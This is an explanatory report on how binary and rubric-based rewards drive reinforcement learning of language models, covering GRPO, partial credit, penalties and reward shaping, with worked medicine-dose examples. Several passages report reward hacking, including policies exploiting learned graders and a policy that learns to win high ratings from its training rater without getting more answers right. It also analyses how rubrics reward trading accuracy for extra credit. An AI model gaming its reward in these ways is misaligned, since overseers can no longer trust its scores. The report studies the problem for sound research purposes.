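# Partial-credit rubrics and right-or-wrong rewards in training language models

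## How a grade becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers of language models use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Unlike pre-training, which needs only text, reinforcement learning needs a numerical grade, called the reward, for each answer the model writes.

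The method for calculating the reward depends on the task. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with a stored solution and return 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A parent's question about a feverish baby has no stored solution, so developers write a list of weighted requirements and have a second language model check which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the requirements met, divided by the total weight. Some researchers also give partial credit on tasks that do have a right answer, in the hope that the model can learn from a half-correct attempt. Whether it can learn from one depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

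### From a group of answers to an update

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Training shifts those probabilities, but a reward alone gives little guidance about which way to shift them, because 0.6 may be an excellent score on a hard question and a poor one on an easy question. The algorithm also needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what the policy usually scores on that prompt.

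Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computing power because it drops the second network and uses the average score of several answers to the same question as the baseline. GRPO is now a common choice in work on rubric rewards.

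1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. The group had 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations of the group.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

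For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an algebra problem and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight had been right, the single wrong answer would have stood at −2.65 and the right ones at only +0.38. The rarer outcome always gets the stronger push. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Other implementations differ slightly, for instance by leaving an answer's own reward out of the average it has to beat.)

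The update in step 4 works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's text. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits the gain from changing a token's probability in one update. Many training runs also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every numerator in GRPO's formula is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Such a group is called a zero-variance group. Only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, because adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged.

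### The right-or-wrong reward

The simplest grader is a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, gave training with a checker its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that report, the model receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Setting the fixed reward to 1 gives the binary reward.

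For example, *DeepSeek-R1* describes rule-based checkers for mathematics and programming. In mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the known answer. In programming, the checker ran the code against test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning that led to the answer. DeepSeek trained one version of its model, R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The company kept learned graders out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, meaning that the measured reward goes up while the policy moves away from what the reward was meant to measure.

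A binary reward can combine a program's check with a language model's judgment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical language model trained with a program that compares the policy's answer with the reference after converting both to lower case and removing everything except letters and digits. This works for multiple-choice questions but less well for diagnoses, since two doctors may write the same disease differently. For diagnoses, a language model therefore reviews the failed matches and awards a 1 if the answer and the reference differ only in how they are written, and a 0 otherwise.

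### Rubrics, and how they got into training

In this report, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt and used to grade any answer to it. Each criterion is a single requirement, which the grader normally marks as met or not met. The criteria are written in ordinary language, so the grader must be able to read them. In training, the grader is almost always another language model, called the judge (or, in some papers, the verifier).

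The idea of steering a model with written standards predates rubrics of this kind. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces it to Constitutional AI in 2022, which applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned natural-language rules into rewards for safe behaviour. Rubrics written for individual prompts became prominent through benchmarks such as HealthBench, released in 2025 to test finished models. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, with some 48,000 criteria written by clinicians.

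Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observed that few people had tried using rubrics as a training reward. Because clinicians' time is expensive, they had language models write the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. In one set of experiments, they trained on 3,500 conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and held back 1,000 others for testing. Their models outscored models trained on plain ratings. Switching to the new reward took little engineering because a rubric score can replace the reward in any algorithm of this family, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes. Some projects now use both kinds of reward. For example, KMed-31B's developers used answer matching for exam questions and diagnoses, and rubrics for open-ended clinical inquiries.

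One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic). The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but safe practice is to correct only part of the deficit at first, and the reference answer is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points each for applying the formula and recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first correction is partial, 3 each for the calculation steps and using the patient's data accurately, and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. A final item, with a weight of −1, concerns failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

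To turn the judge's verdicts into one number, the usual method is the additive score: add up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divide by the total weight. With k criteria, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If the weights are positive, the result lies between 0 and 1. Some versions also allow partial credit within a criterion. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the judge can award anything from zero up to a criterion's full weight.

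The binary reward is the simplest case of this formula. Gunjal and colleagues point out that if a rubric's only criterion is "the answer is correct", with a weight of 1, the additive score is either 1 or 0. The two rewards differ in how many things the grader checks and how it combines the results, so one can move gradually from one to the other. The reward for DeepSeek's R1-Zero was already in effect a rubric with two criteria, since it added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight.

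### The 300 mg example

Suppose, for example, that a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so the right answer is 300 mg. The rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 10. Answer A is just "300 mg". Answer B multiplies 20 by 25 instead of 15 and gets 500 mg, but it shows the multiplication, gives the correct interval between doses and the daily maximum, and warns the parent about other medicines that contain the same drug.

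| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 5 | met | not met |
| Shows a calculation | 2 | not met | met |
| States the interval between doses | 1 | not met | met |
| States the daily maximum | 1 | not met | met |
| Warns about other medicines containing the drug | 1 | not met | met |
| **Additive score** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Binary reward** | | **1** | **0** |

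Answer B gets credit for showing a calculation, even though the calculation is wrong, because the criterion requires only that the answer include one. The judge has applied the rubric correctly.

If these two answers formed a whole group, the binary reward would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and GRPO would make the correct dose more likely. Under the additive score, both advantages would be zero because B makes up for failing on the dose by meeting easier criteria. Researchers call this compensation. But the binary reward gives B the same score as an answer that says only "500 mg", even though a parent would learn something useful from B's warning about other medicines.

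### Penalties and negative weights

Rubric writers often want to take points off for harmful or false content, and conventions for doing this vary. For example, a writer could add a sixth item to the dose rubric, "advises a double dose after a missed one", with a weight of −2.

The HealthBench rule, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes it, subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights. Answer A still scores 5/10, or 0.5. If it had also recommended the double dose, it would score 3/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training in medicine and other fields, uses this rule for its standard training reward and clips negative scores to 0.

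*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward differently. An answer earns the two points by avoiding the error, and the divisor is the sum of all the weights with their minus signs removed, here 12. Answer A now scores 7/12, or 0.58, and with the bad advice it scores 5/12, or 0.42. A blank page scores 2/12, since it too avoids the error. Every weight in that study's training data was positive, so the rules for negative weights never applied. Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic by wording pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". These criteria carry a positive weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

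Before clipping, the second score is always the first with a constant added and the scale changed. In the example, it is (points + 2)/12 instead of points/10. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes both changes, so without clipping the two rules produce identical advantages. Division by the total weight cancels in the same way, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this when it trains on randomly shortened rubrics. Normalising still lets people compare scores across prompts, which is the reason Gunjal and colleagues give for it.

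Clipping each answer's score at zero changes the training signal. An answer that gives the wrong dose, meets none of the other positive criteria and recommends doubling up scores −2. Clipping raises its score to 0, the same as a blank answer's, so when those two are the alternatives, the penalty no longer pushes the policy away from the bad advice. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* clips only the average over all conversations in its HealthBench evaluations, so a negative score on one conversation still lowers the overall score.

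The wording of a penalty also has to match its sign. In the data that Gunjal and colleagues published, one chemistry rubric gives a weight of −1 to the item that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds. Taken literally, this item subtracts a point from an answer that meets the requirement. Their training runs avoided the problem by using the positive weights above instead of the rubric's numbers.

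### Who does the adding

The methods described so far use what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, in which the judge returns a separate verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts using the weights. The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" in place of numerical weights, and returns one overall score. In their experiments, that score was a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

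Aggregation is explicit as long as the verdicts stay separate until they are summed, whether the judge is called once or several times. Gunjal and colleagues describe evaluating each criterion independently, but in *Rubric Dropout* the judge grades all the criteria in a single call, and Bhattarai and colleagues likewise ask for one structured reply with a score for each.

With explicit aggregation, answers A and B must tie at 0.5 once the judge has returned the verdicts in the table. With implicit aggregation, a judge that reads the whole list might instead mark B down heavily for a dangerous overdose, or rate it above A for its thoroughness. The developer doesn't have to choose weights by hand, but the score is harder to audit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that in the related case where a judge compares two answers on the full rubric, each criterion influences the verdict only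 in combination with all the others, so the verdict alone can't show which criterion decided it.

That limitation partly applies to explicit sums too. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser receives only a single number, without the criteria that produced it. But explicit aggregation guarantees that the gap between two answers' rewards equals the sum of their weighted differences on the individual criteria, so a developer can look up afterwards how much each criterion contributed. KMed-31B's developers used both methods in sequence. They started with an implicit rating against rubrics written in advance, then switched to a weighted sum over criteria that a language model generated during training from the policy's own answers and those of four other models.

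### Other graded rewards

Rubric scores are easy to confuse with three other rewards that can also take values between right and wrong.

For a plain rating, a judge is given the prompt and the answer, but no list of criteria, and scores the answer from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this as a baseline, along with a version in which the judge is also given a reference answer. Implicit aggregation produces the same kind of score, but the judge is given the rubric.

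A preference-trained reward model is a neural network that has learned to score answers by training on many pairs in which a person or another model preferred one answer to the other. DeepSeek used about 66,000 such pairs to train R1's helpfulness reward model, which scored responses to general prompts that no checker could grade. A preference-trained model's standards are implicit in its parameters, and preference data carry less detail than rubric verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out which of two answers is better from their verdicts on a shared rubric, but can't recover the verdicts from the preference.

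Process rewards are based on the steps of a solution, as well as or instead of its result. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so two parts of one answer can receive different advantages. A rubric may contain a criterion about reasoning, such as "shows a calculation", but the judge applies it to the finished answer, and basic GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If Answer B does better than the rest of its group, the points for its warning about other medicines also make "500 mg" more likely.

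## What partial credit tells the learner that a binary reward does not

On a very hard prompt, most groups contain only wrong answers, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups if the reward is binary. A rubric can still rank the wrong answers, which is the main technical argument for partial credit. How strong this argument is depends on how often all the answers in a group get the same reward, and on whether the wrong answers the rubric ranks higher are closer to being right.

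### How often all the rewards are equal

Let p be the probability that a single answer from the policy is right. The policy writes the G answers in a group independently of one another, so all of them are right with probability p^G, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Adding the two gives the chance of a zero-variance group:

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one answer is right | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
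|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

With eight answers per group, a policy that is right half the time wastes fewer than 1% of groups by getting every answer right or every answer wrong. At a success rate of 10% it wastes 43% of them, and at 1%, 92%. The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 90% also wastes 43%, but there the policy has little left to learn about getting the answer right, so the loss matters more on hard prompts.

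Prompts on which every attempt fails can make up much of a training set. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 41.7% of the prompts in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 79.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One full pass of GRPO training reduced these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%. *VeriGate* also points out that a group of all-wrong answers can do harm. If training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the penalty still acts when the reward gives no direction, and it can pull the policy back from what it has already learned.

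### Eight wrong doses

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about the 20 kg child, all with the wrong dose. Seven still earn points on the other criteria, so the rubric scores are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.122.

| Rubric score | Number of answers | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.63 |
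| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | +0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | +1.63 |

The top answer might show a calculation and state both the interval between doses and the daily maximum. GRPO makes all of that more likely, along with the answer's wrong dose. The scores now give the update a direction, but nothing in them specifically favors 300 mg.

Rewarding calculations may still lead the policy to the correct dose. If it gets the dose right more often when it writes out the multiplication, this reward will eventually produce a few correct doses, which the 5-point criterion can then reinforce. But if the policy usually multiplies by 25, the reward will produce more answers that show the working for the wrong dose, 500 mg. Stating the interval between doses is useful to the parent but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

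*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes the benefit of a rubric as resolution, meaning that a score built from several criteria can take many values, while a binary reward has two. The five criteria in the dose rubric can be met or missed in 32 combinations, although the weights allow only 11 different totals. The extra resolution also helps at the other end of the scale, when all eight answers give 300 mg. The binary reward is again the same for all of them, but the rubric still scores a bare "300 mg" differently from an answer that includes the warnings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the term "conjunctive grouping" for criteria that earn credit only when they are all met. If every criterion is in one such group, the extra resolution is lost because the reward can only be 1 or 0.

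Partial credit is more likely to lead to the right answer if it rewards steps that the right answer needs. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks hard mathematics problems into sub-questions with known answers. The policy answers them in order before attempting the main problem, and it gets credit for a sub-answer only if that one and all the earlier ones are right. An answer that wrongly starts from 25 mg per kilogram would therefore get nothing for multiplying correctly. An initial check found that success on the main problem rose with the number of opening sub-questions the model got right. After training on 2,400 problems, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on four mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for GRPO on final answers alone. The gain can't all be attributed to partial credit, because the sub-questions appear in the prompt and guide the policy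 as well as giving it more ways to earn reward.

*VeriGate* reports the opposite result, with a graded score that was less closely tied to correctness. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to rate each step of a solution and multiplied the ratings together. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on this product alone scored 14.2% on MATH-500, a standard test set, against 39.8% for one trained on a binary reward. On a set of especially hard prompts, the ratings rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. In another comparison, the policy's answers averaged 0.51 from the rating model used in training but only 0.03 from a different one, so the policy had mostly learned to produce answers that the first model rated highly.

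The proposed remedy keeps the binary reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step ratings only when every answer is wrong, and applies them step by step instead of as a product. This version reached 41.6% on MATH-500, slightly above the binary reward, but it too improved correctness little on the hardest prompts.

### Two experiments with sparse rewards

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, compared binary and graded rewards for a model that rewrites questions as search queries. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, had financial search in mind but ran the experiment on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model produced eight rewrites of each question, and a fixed search system retrieved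 passages for each rewrite.

The binary reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared near the top of the results and 0 otherwise. In 18.34% of groups, all eight rewrites scored 0. Some of these rewrites came closer than others, but the reward didn't reflect this. With a cut-off at rank 3, for example, a rewrite that brings the right passage up to rank 7 scores the same as one that doesn't find it at all.

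The graded reward combined a retrieval score with a rubric. The retrieval score rose with the rank and number of useful passages, and fell if the rewrite dropped important words or was badly formed. The rubric was based on expert grades and explanations for about 100 rewrites. A judge scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), naming the key people, places or dates (0.25), being specific (0.25), and being a clean search query (0.15). The researchers tried giving the rubric 15%, 30% and 45% of the total reward.

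Before any training, one study applied every reward to the same rewrites and search results and counted the groups in which the rewards differed. It then trained a policy on each reward and tested each policy on 9,000 questions.

| Reward used in training | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top 3 results | Answer in top 10 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
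| No training, prompted rewrite | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Retrieval score plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% |

Training on the binary reward achieved almost nothing. The retrieval score produced six times as many usable groups, but the resulting policy was still no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric increased the number of usable groups only slightly, but only this change clearly improved on the original question. Bansal and colleagues conclude that variance in the reward lets training continue, while the content of the reward determines whether the policy improves. Two other judges, which were not given the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher when the policy had been trained with it (0.755 against 0.743, for searches that returned three passages).

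If the 18.34% of all-fail groups come from a sample comparable to the one behind the 6.5% figure, then every rewrite succeeded in about three-quarters of all groups. The formula for p wouldn't predict this from the average success rate, because a policy that succeeds on every question with probability 0.8 would have zero variance in only 17% of groups of eight. Most questions here must have been reliably easy or reliably hard. So much of the variance that the graded rewards added must have come from ranking rewrites that already worked.

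In the training comparison, the team redrew zero-variance groups for the graded rewards but not for the binary one, because they thought redrawing would hide the problem they wanted to show. Some of the difference in search quality may therefore come from the redrawing. This doesn't affect the counts made before training.

Small groups make the problem worse. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from stored records of earlier conversations. Their single graphics processor could handle only four answers per group, while earlier work had used about 128. Their first reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Over several hundred training steps, the model never produced an exact match and received only a small bonus for using the right format.

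They then switched to F1, a measure of word overlap. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gave GRPO a usable training signal.

Partial credit helped here partly because exact match was too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks which music service they have been using, and the reference answer is "Spotify". A trained model replied with a full sentence that named Spotify and the kind of music the user listened to. This answer is correct, but exact match would give it 0, and its F1 score is only about 0.13 because 13 of its 14 words aren't in the reference. A binary reward from a judge that accepts different wording would give it full marks.

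The gains were also small. The best training mix raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another, while a separate judge's average ratings fell slightly on both. He and colleagues show that a graded reward can get training started where exact match can't, but they offer little evidence that it improved the answers.

### Small differences and judge errors

GRPO can learn from rewards with a standard deviation of only 0.03 because it divides by the standard deviation. The same division magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose all eight answers to the dose question deserve 0.2, but the judge wrongly credits one with stating the daily maximum and gives it 0.3. The group's mean is then 0.2125 and its standard deviation is 0.033, so the misjudged answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Under a binary reward, the only correct answer in a group of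 eight would get the same +2.65.

In the more varied group from the earlier table, the same mistake on one of the 0.2 answers would have raised that answer's advantage from 0 to only 0.69. Judge noise distorts advantages most when the answers are about equally good, because the judge's errors are then the only differences between their scores.

A checker can make mistakes too, and if it passes one wrong answer in a group of eight and fails the rest, that answer also gets an advantage of +2.65. But a five-criterion rubric requires 40 verdicts for a group of eight, while a binary reward requires eight. If each verdict had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 55% of groups would contain at least one error under the rubric and 15% under the binary reward. *Rubric-Grounded RL* argues that independent errors tend to average out over many criteria. This does make the total score steadier, but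 GRPO then rescales whatever differences remain.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the group's standard deviation and use the reward minus the group's average. The misjudged answer would then get an advantage of only 0.0875, a tenth of what a lone correct dose would get under a binary reward. However, prompts whose answers have small but real differences in quality would also have less influence on training.

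### Normalising each reward separately

As the tie between Answers A and B showed, a sum also hides which criteria an answer met.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that normalising the total reward loses still more information. Suppose two answers are scored with two yes-or-no rewards, one for format and one for correctness, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the answers equal and opposite advantages, which are the same size whether the second answer earns one reward or both. Training therefore reinforces the second answer no more strongly for meeting both criteria than for meeting one.

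Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. Applied to a rubric, where c_ij is 1 if answer i meets criterion j and 0 if not, the calculation is

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, \frac{c_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}(c_{1j}, \dots, c_{Gj})}{\operatorname{std}(c_{1j}, \dots, c_{Gj})}$$

A criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, contributes nothing. A last step rescales the results across the training batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-answer example, an answer that wins on both rewards now gets twice the advantage of an answer that wins on only one.

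Normalising each reward separately can't break every tie. Suppose three answers each earn one of the two rewards: two have the right format and the third is correct. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards add up to zero for every answer, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case where their method recovers a signal. Answers A and B in the dose example also remain tied, because A gains 5 for the dose and loses 5 on everything else.

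In experiments on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, up from 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted its output correctly 80.7% of the time, up from 76.3%, averaged over five runs. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy, but the model never learned the format, so removing the division isn't a safe fix for noise in every setting.

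GDPO doesn't prevent an easy reward from crowding out a hard one. In a mathematics experiment, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of no more than 4,000 tokens. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO both quickly learned to write short answers, but their accuracy fell at first. A 7-billion-parameter model that had solved 55.4% of the AIME competition problems before training solved 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. Halving the weight on the length reward made little difference to how many answers exceeded the limit, since a lower weight doesn't make a reward harder to earn.

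These experiments involved two or three rewards, far fewer than the criteria in a typical rubric. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) normalises each criterion separately, which means dividing by more small standard deviations and so creates more chances to amplify noise. The method therefore ignores a criterion unless its reliability is at least 0.8, at least six of the eight answers have valid scores, and the scores vary by more than a set minimum. It also limits each normalised value to between −5 and +5. On a yes-or-no criterion, most of these guards wouldn't stop a single false credit. If one answer is wrongly marked "met" and the other seven "not met", the standard deviation is 0.33, well above the minimum of 0.05, and the false credit's normalised value is 2.65, which is within the limits, so only the reliability requirement is left to exclude it.

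### Keeping a binary reward informative

Researchers who prefer to keep a binary reward have several ways to get more out of it.

The most direct remedy is to generate more answers per prompt. But at a success rate of 1%, even 64 answers leave a 53% chance that none succeeds and the group is useless, and it takes about 230 to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of answers, and He and colleagues found that a large group may not fit on the available hardware.

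Another approach, used by the GRPO variant DAPO, is to discard zero-variance groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Every update then uses informative groups, but generating the discarded answers still takes computing time. When the policy is right one time in ten, it must generate about 1.8 groups of eight answers for each usable group. At one in a hundred, it must generate about 13 groups, or just over 100 answers. Discarding also removes the hardest prompts from training for as long as the policy fails on them.

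Filtering out questions whose rewards would barely vary takes less compute if it happens before any answers are generated. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) train a small second model to predict how much the rewards for a question will vary, and usually pick the question with the highest prediction from a random pool. The model predicts the standard deviation of a binary reward, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate. This is largest when the policy is right half the time. Their analysis shows that the same quantity limits how strong the average update can be. The limit at a 1% success rate is a fifth of the limit at 50%, so sampling more answers per question doesn't by itself make a very hard question as instructive as a moderate one.

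On a collection of more than three million mathematics problems, five models needed 28% to 64% fewer updates to match the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. One of the eight graphics processors had to run the selector, so Mahrooghi and colleagues trained the policy on the other seven with smaller batches. The method works best with a large supply of questions. It also postpones the hardest ones in the hope that the model will be able to solve them after practising on easier questions.

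Hints can help the policy with a problem it has almost no chance of solving, which choosing and resampling prompts can't do. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the problem, one of the policy's failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes several hints. The policy then tries again with each hint. If a hint produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, that group of answers replaces the original group, in which every answer was wrong. The reward is still binary, but the developer needs reference solutions, has to train the second model, and has to sample a new group of answers for every hint.

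A hint can also make the problem too easy to teach anything. The authors contrast a suggestion to try factoring an expression with a hint that gives the factors. To measure the difference, they compare how probable each correct answer is with the hint and without it. The average gap between the two log-probabilities, ρ, gives a lower bound on the unaided success rate p in terms of the hinted rate p_h:

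$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

If the policy succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 1.6, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 10% without the hint. Xia and colleagues therefore reward the second model for hints that produce mixed groups while keeping this gap small. They report better results than GRPO alone or earlier hint methods. In the dose example, "start from the recommended dose per kilogram" would be a useful hint, while "15 times 20 is 300" would produce right answers that the policy might be unable to repeat on its own.

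## Partial credit where right and wrong can be checked

Answers in code and mathematics are less open to dispute than advice to a worried parent, where people can reasonably disagree about how much credit a warning deserves. A program passes its tests or fails them, and most competition problems have a single answer. Researchers can therefore train one policy on a binary reward and another on partial credit, then count how often each gets the right result. The results they should expect depend partly on whether the partial credit changes which answer scores highest.

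### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A learner that rarely reaches its goal gets few rewards, so designers of reinforcement learning systems have long added rewards for progress toward it. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach the wrong behavior. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) cite a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards for moving toward its goal but lost nothing for moving away.

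Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards are safe whatever the task. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how promising the situation is. When the learner moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount on future rewards, which language-model training usually sets to 1. The learner gains by entering a promising situation and pays the gain back by leaving it. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If all finished attempts have the same potential, this total is the same whatever the learner does. A policy that is best with the extra rewards is then also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved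 a converse: for any extra reward that doesn't have this form, someone can construct a task in which adding it makes a different policy best.

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. A safe shaping reward could give 0.2 when the policy writes "20 × 15" in answer to the dose question, but it would have to take the 0.2 back before the answer ended. A rubric lets the policy keep the points. Its credit depends on features of the finished answer, so two finished answers can end up with different totals, and the theorem no longer applies. The theory therefore doesn't rule out harm from rubric points, though this doesn't prove that they do harm on any particular task.

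A safe shaping reward would not help basic GRPO either, which uses one score per answer. The extra rewards would add the same amount to every answer in the group and leave the advantages unchanged. They can help only an algorithm that credits different parts of an answer separately. With one score per answer, any partial credit that affects the update also changes what the policy is trained to maximise.

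### How much weight correctness needs

A weaker requirement is that every right answer should score higher than every wrong one. Suppose one criterion in a rubric is correctness, with a share w of the total weight. All weights are positive, and an answer can meet or miss the other criteria whether or not it is right. The worst right answer meets only the correctness criterion and scores w. The best wrong answer meets everything else and scores 1 − w. So the requirement holds only if

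$$w > 1 - w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the 300 mg example, the dose carries half the weight, so an answer giving only the right dose tied with a thorough answer that got the dose wrong. Rubrics written for training can give the correct amount much less weight. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommending about 150 milliequivalents earns 5 of the 22 positive points. An answer that did everything else well but recommended a dangerous amount could therefore score 0.77, while an answer that gave only the right amount would score 0.23.

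Penalties increase the weight that correctness needs, because a right answer can lose points too. If it can lose a share n of the positive weight, the worst right answer scores w − n, and correctness needs more than (1 + n)/2 of the positive weight. The 2-point penalty for advising a double dose makes n = 0.2, so the right dose would need more than 60% of that weight.

A majority of the weight protects the ranking of individual answers, but training raises the policy's average score. Let p be the chance that the policy's answer is right and q the average share of the other credit that it earns. The expected score is

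$$w\,p + (1 - w)\,q$$

Suppose the correct dose is worth 60% of the score. If the policy answers briefly, it gets the dose right 90% of the time and earns a quarter of the remaining credit, for an average score of 0.64. If it writes a long answer full of warnings and intervals, it earns all the remaining credit but gets the dose right only 70% of the time, perhaps because it spends less effort on the arithmetic. Its average score is then 0.82. Training therefore favors the long answers, even though every answer with the right dose outscores every answer with the wrong one.

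In general, the policy gains by giving up some accuracy, Δp, for more of the other credit, Δq, whenever

$$\Delta p < \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta q$$

If correctness carries 60% of the weight, a model that goes from earning none of the other credit to earning all of it can lose up to 67 percentage points of accuracy without lowering its average reward. The limit falls to 25 points when correctness carries 80% of the weight, and to 11 points at 90%. The incentive to trade accuracy for other credit disappears only when correctness carries all the weight.

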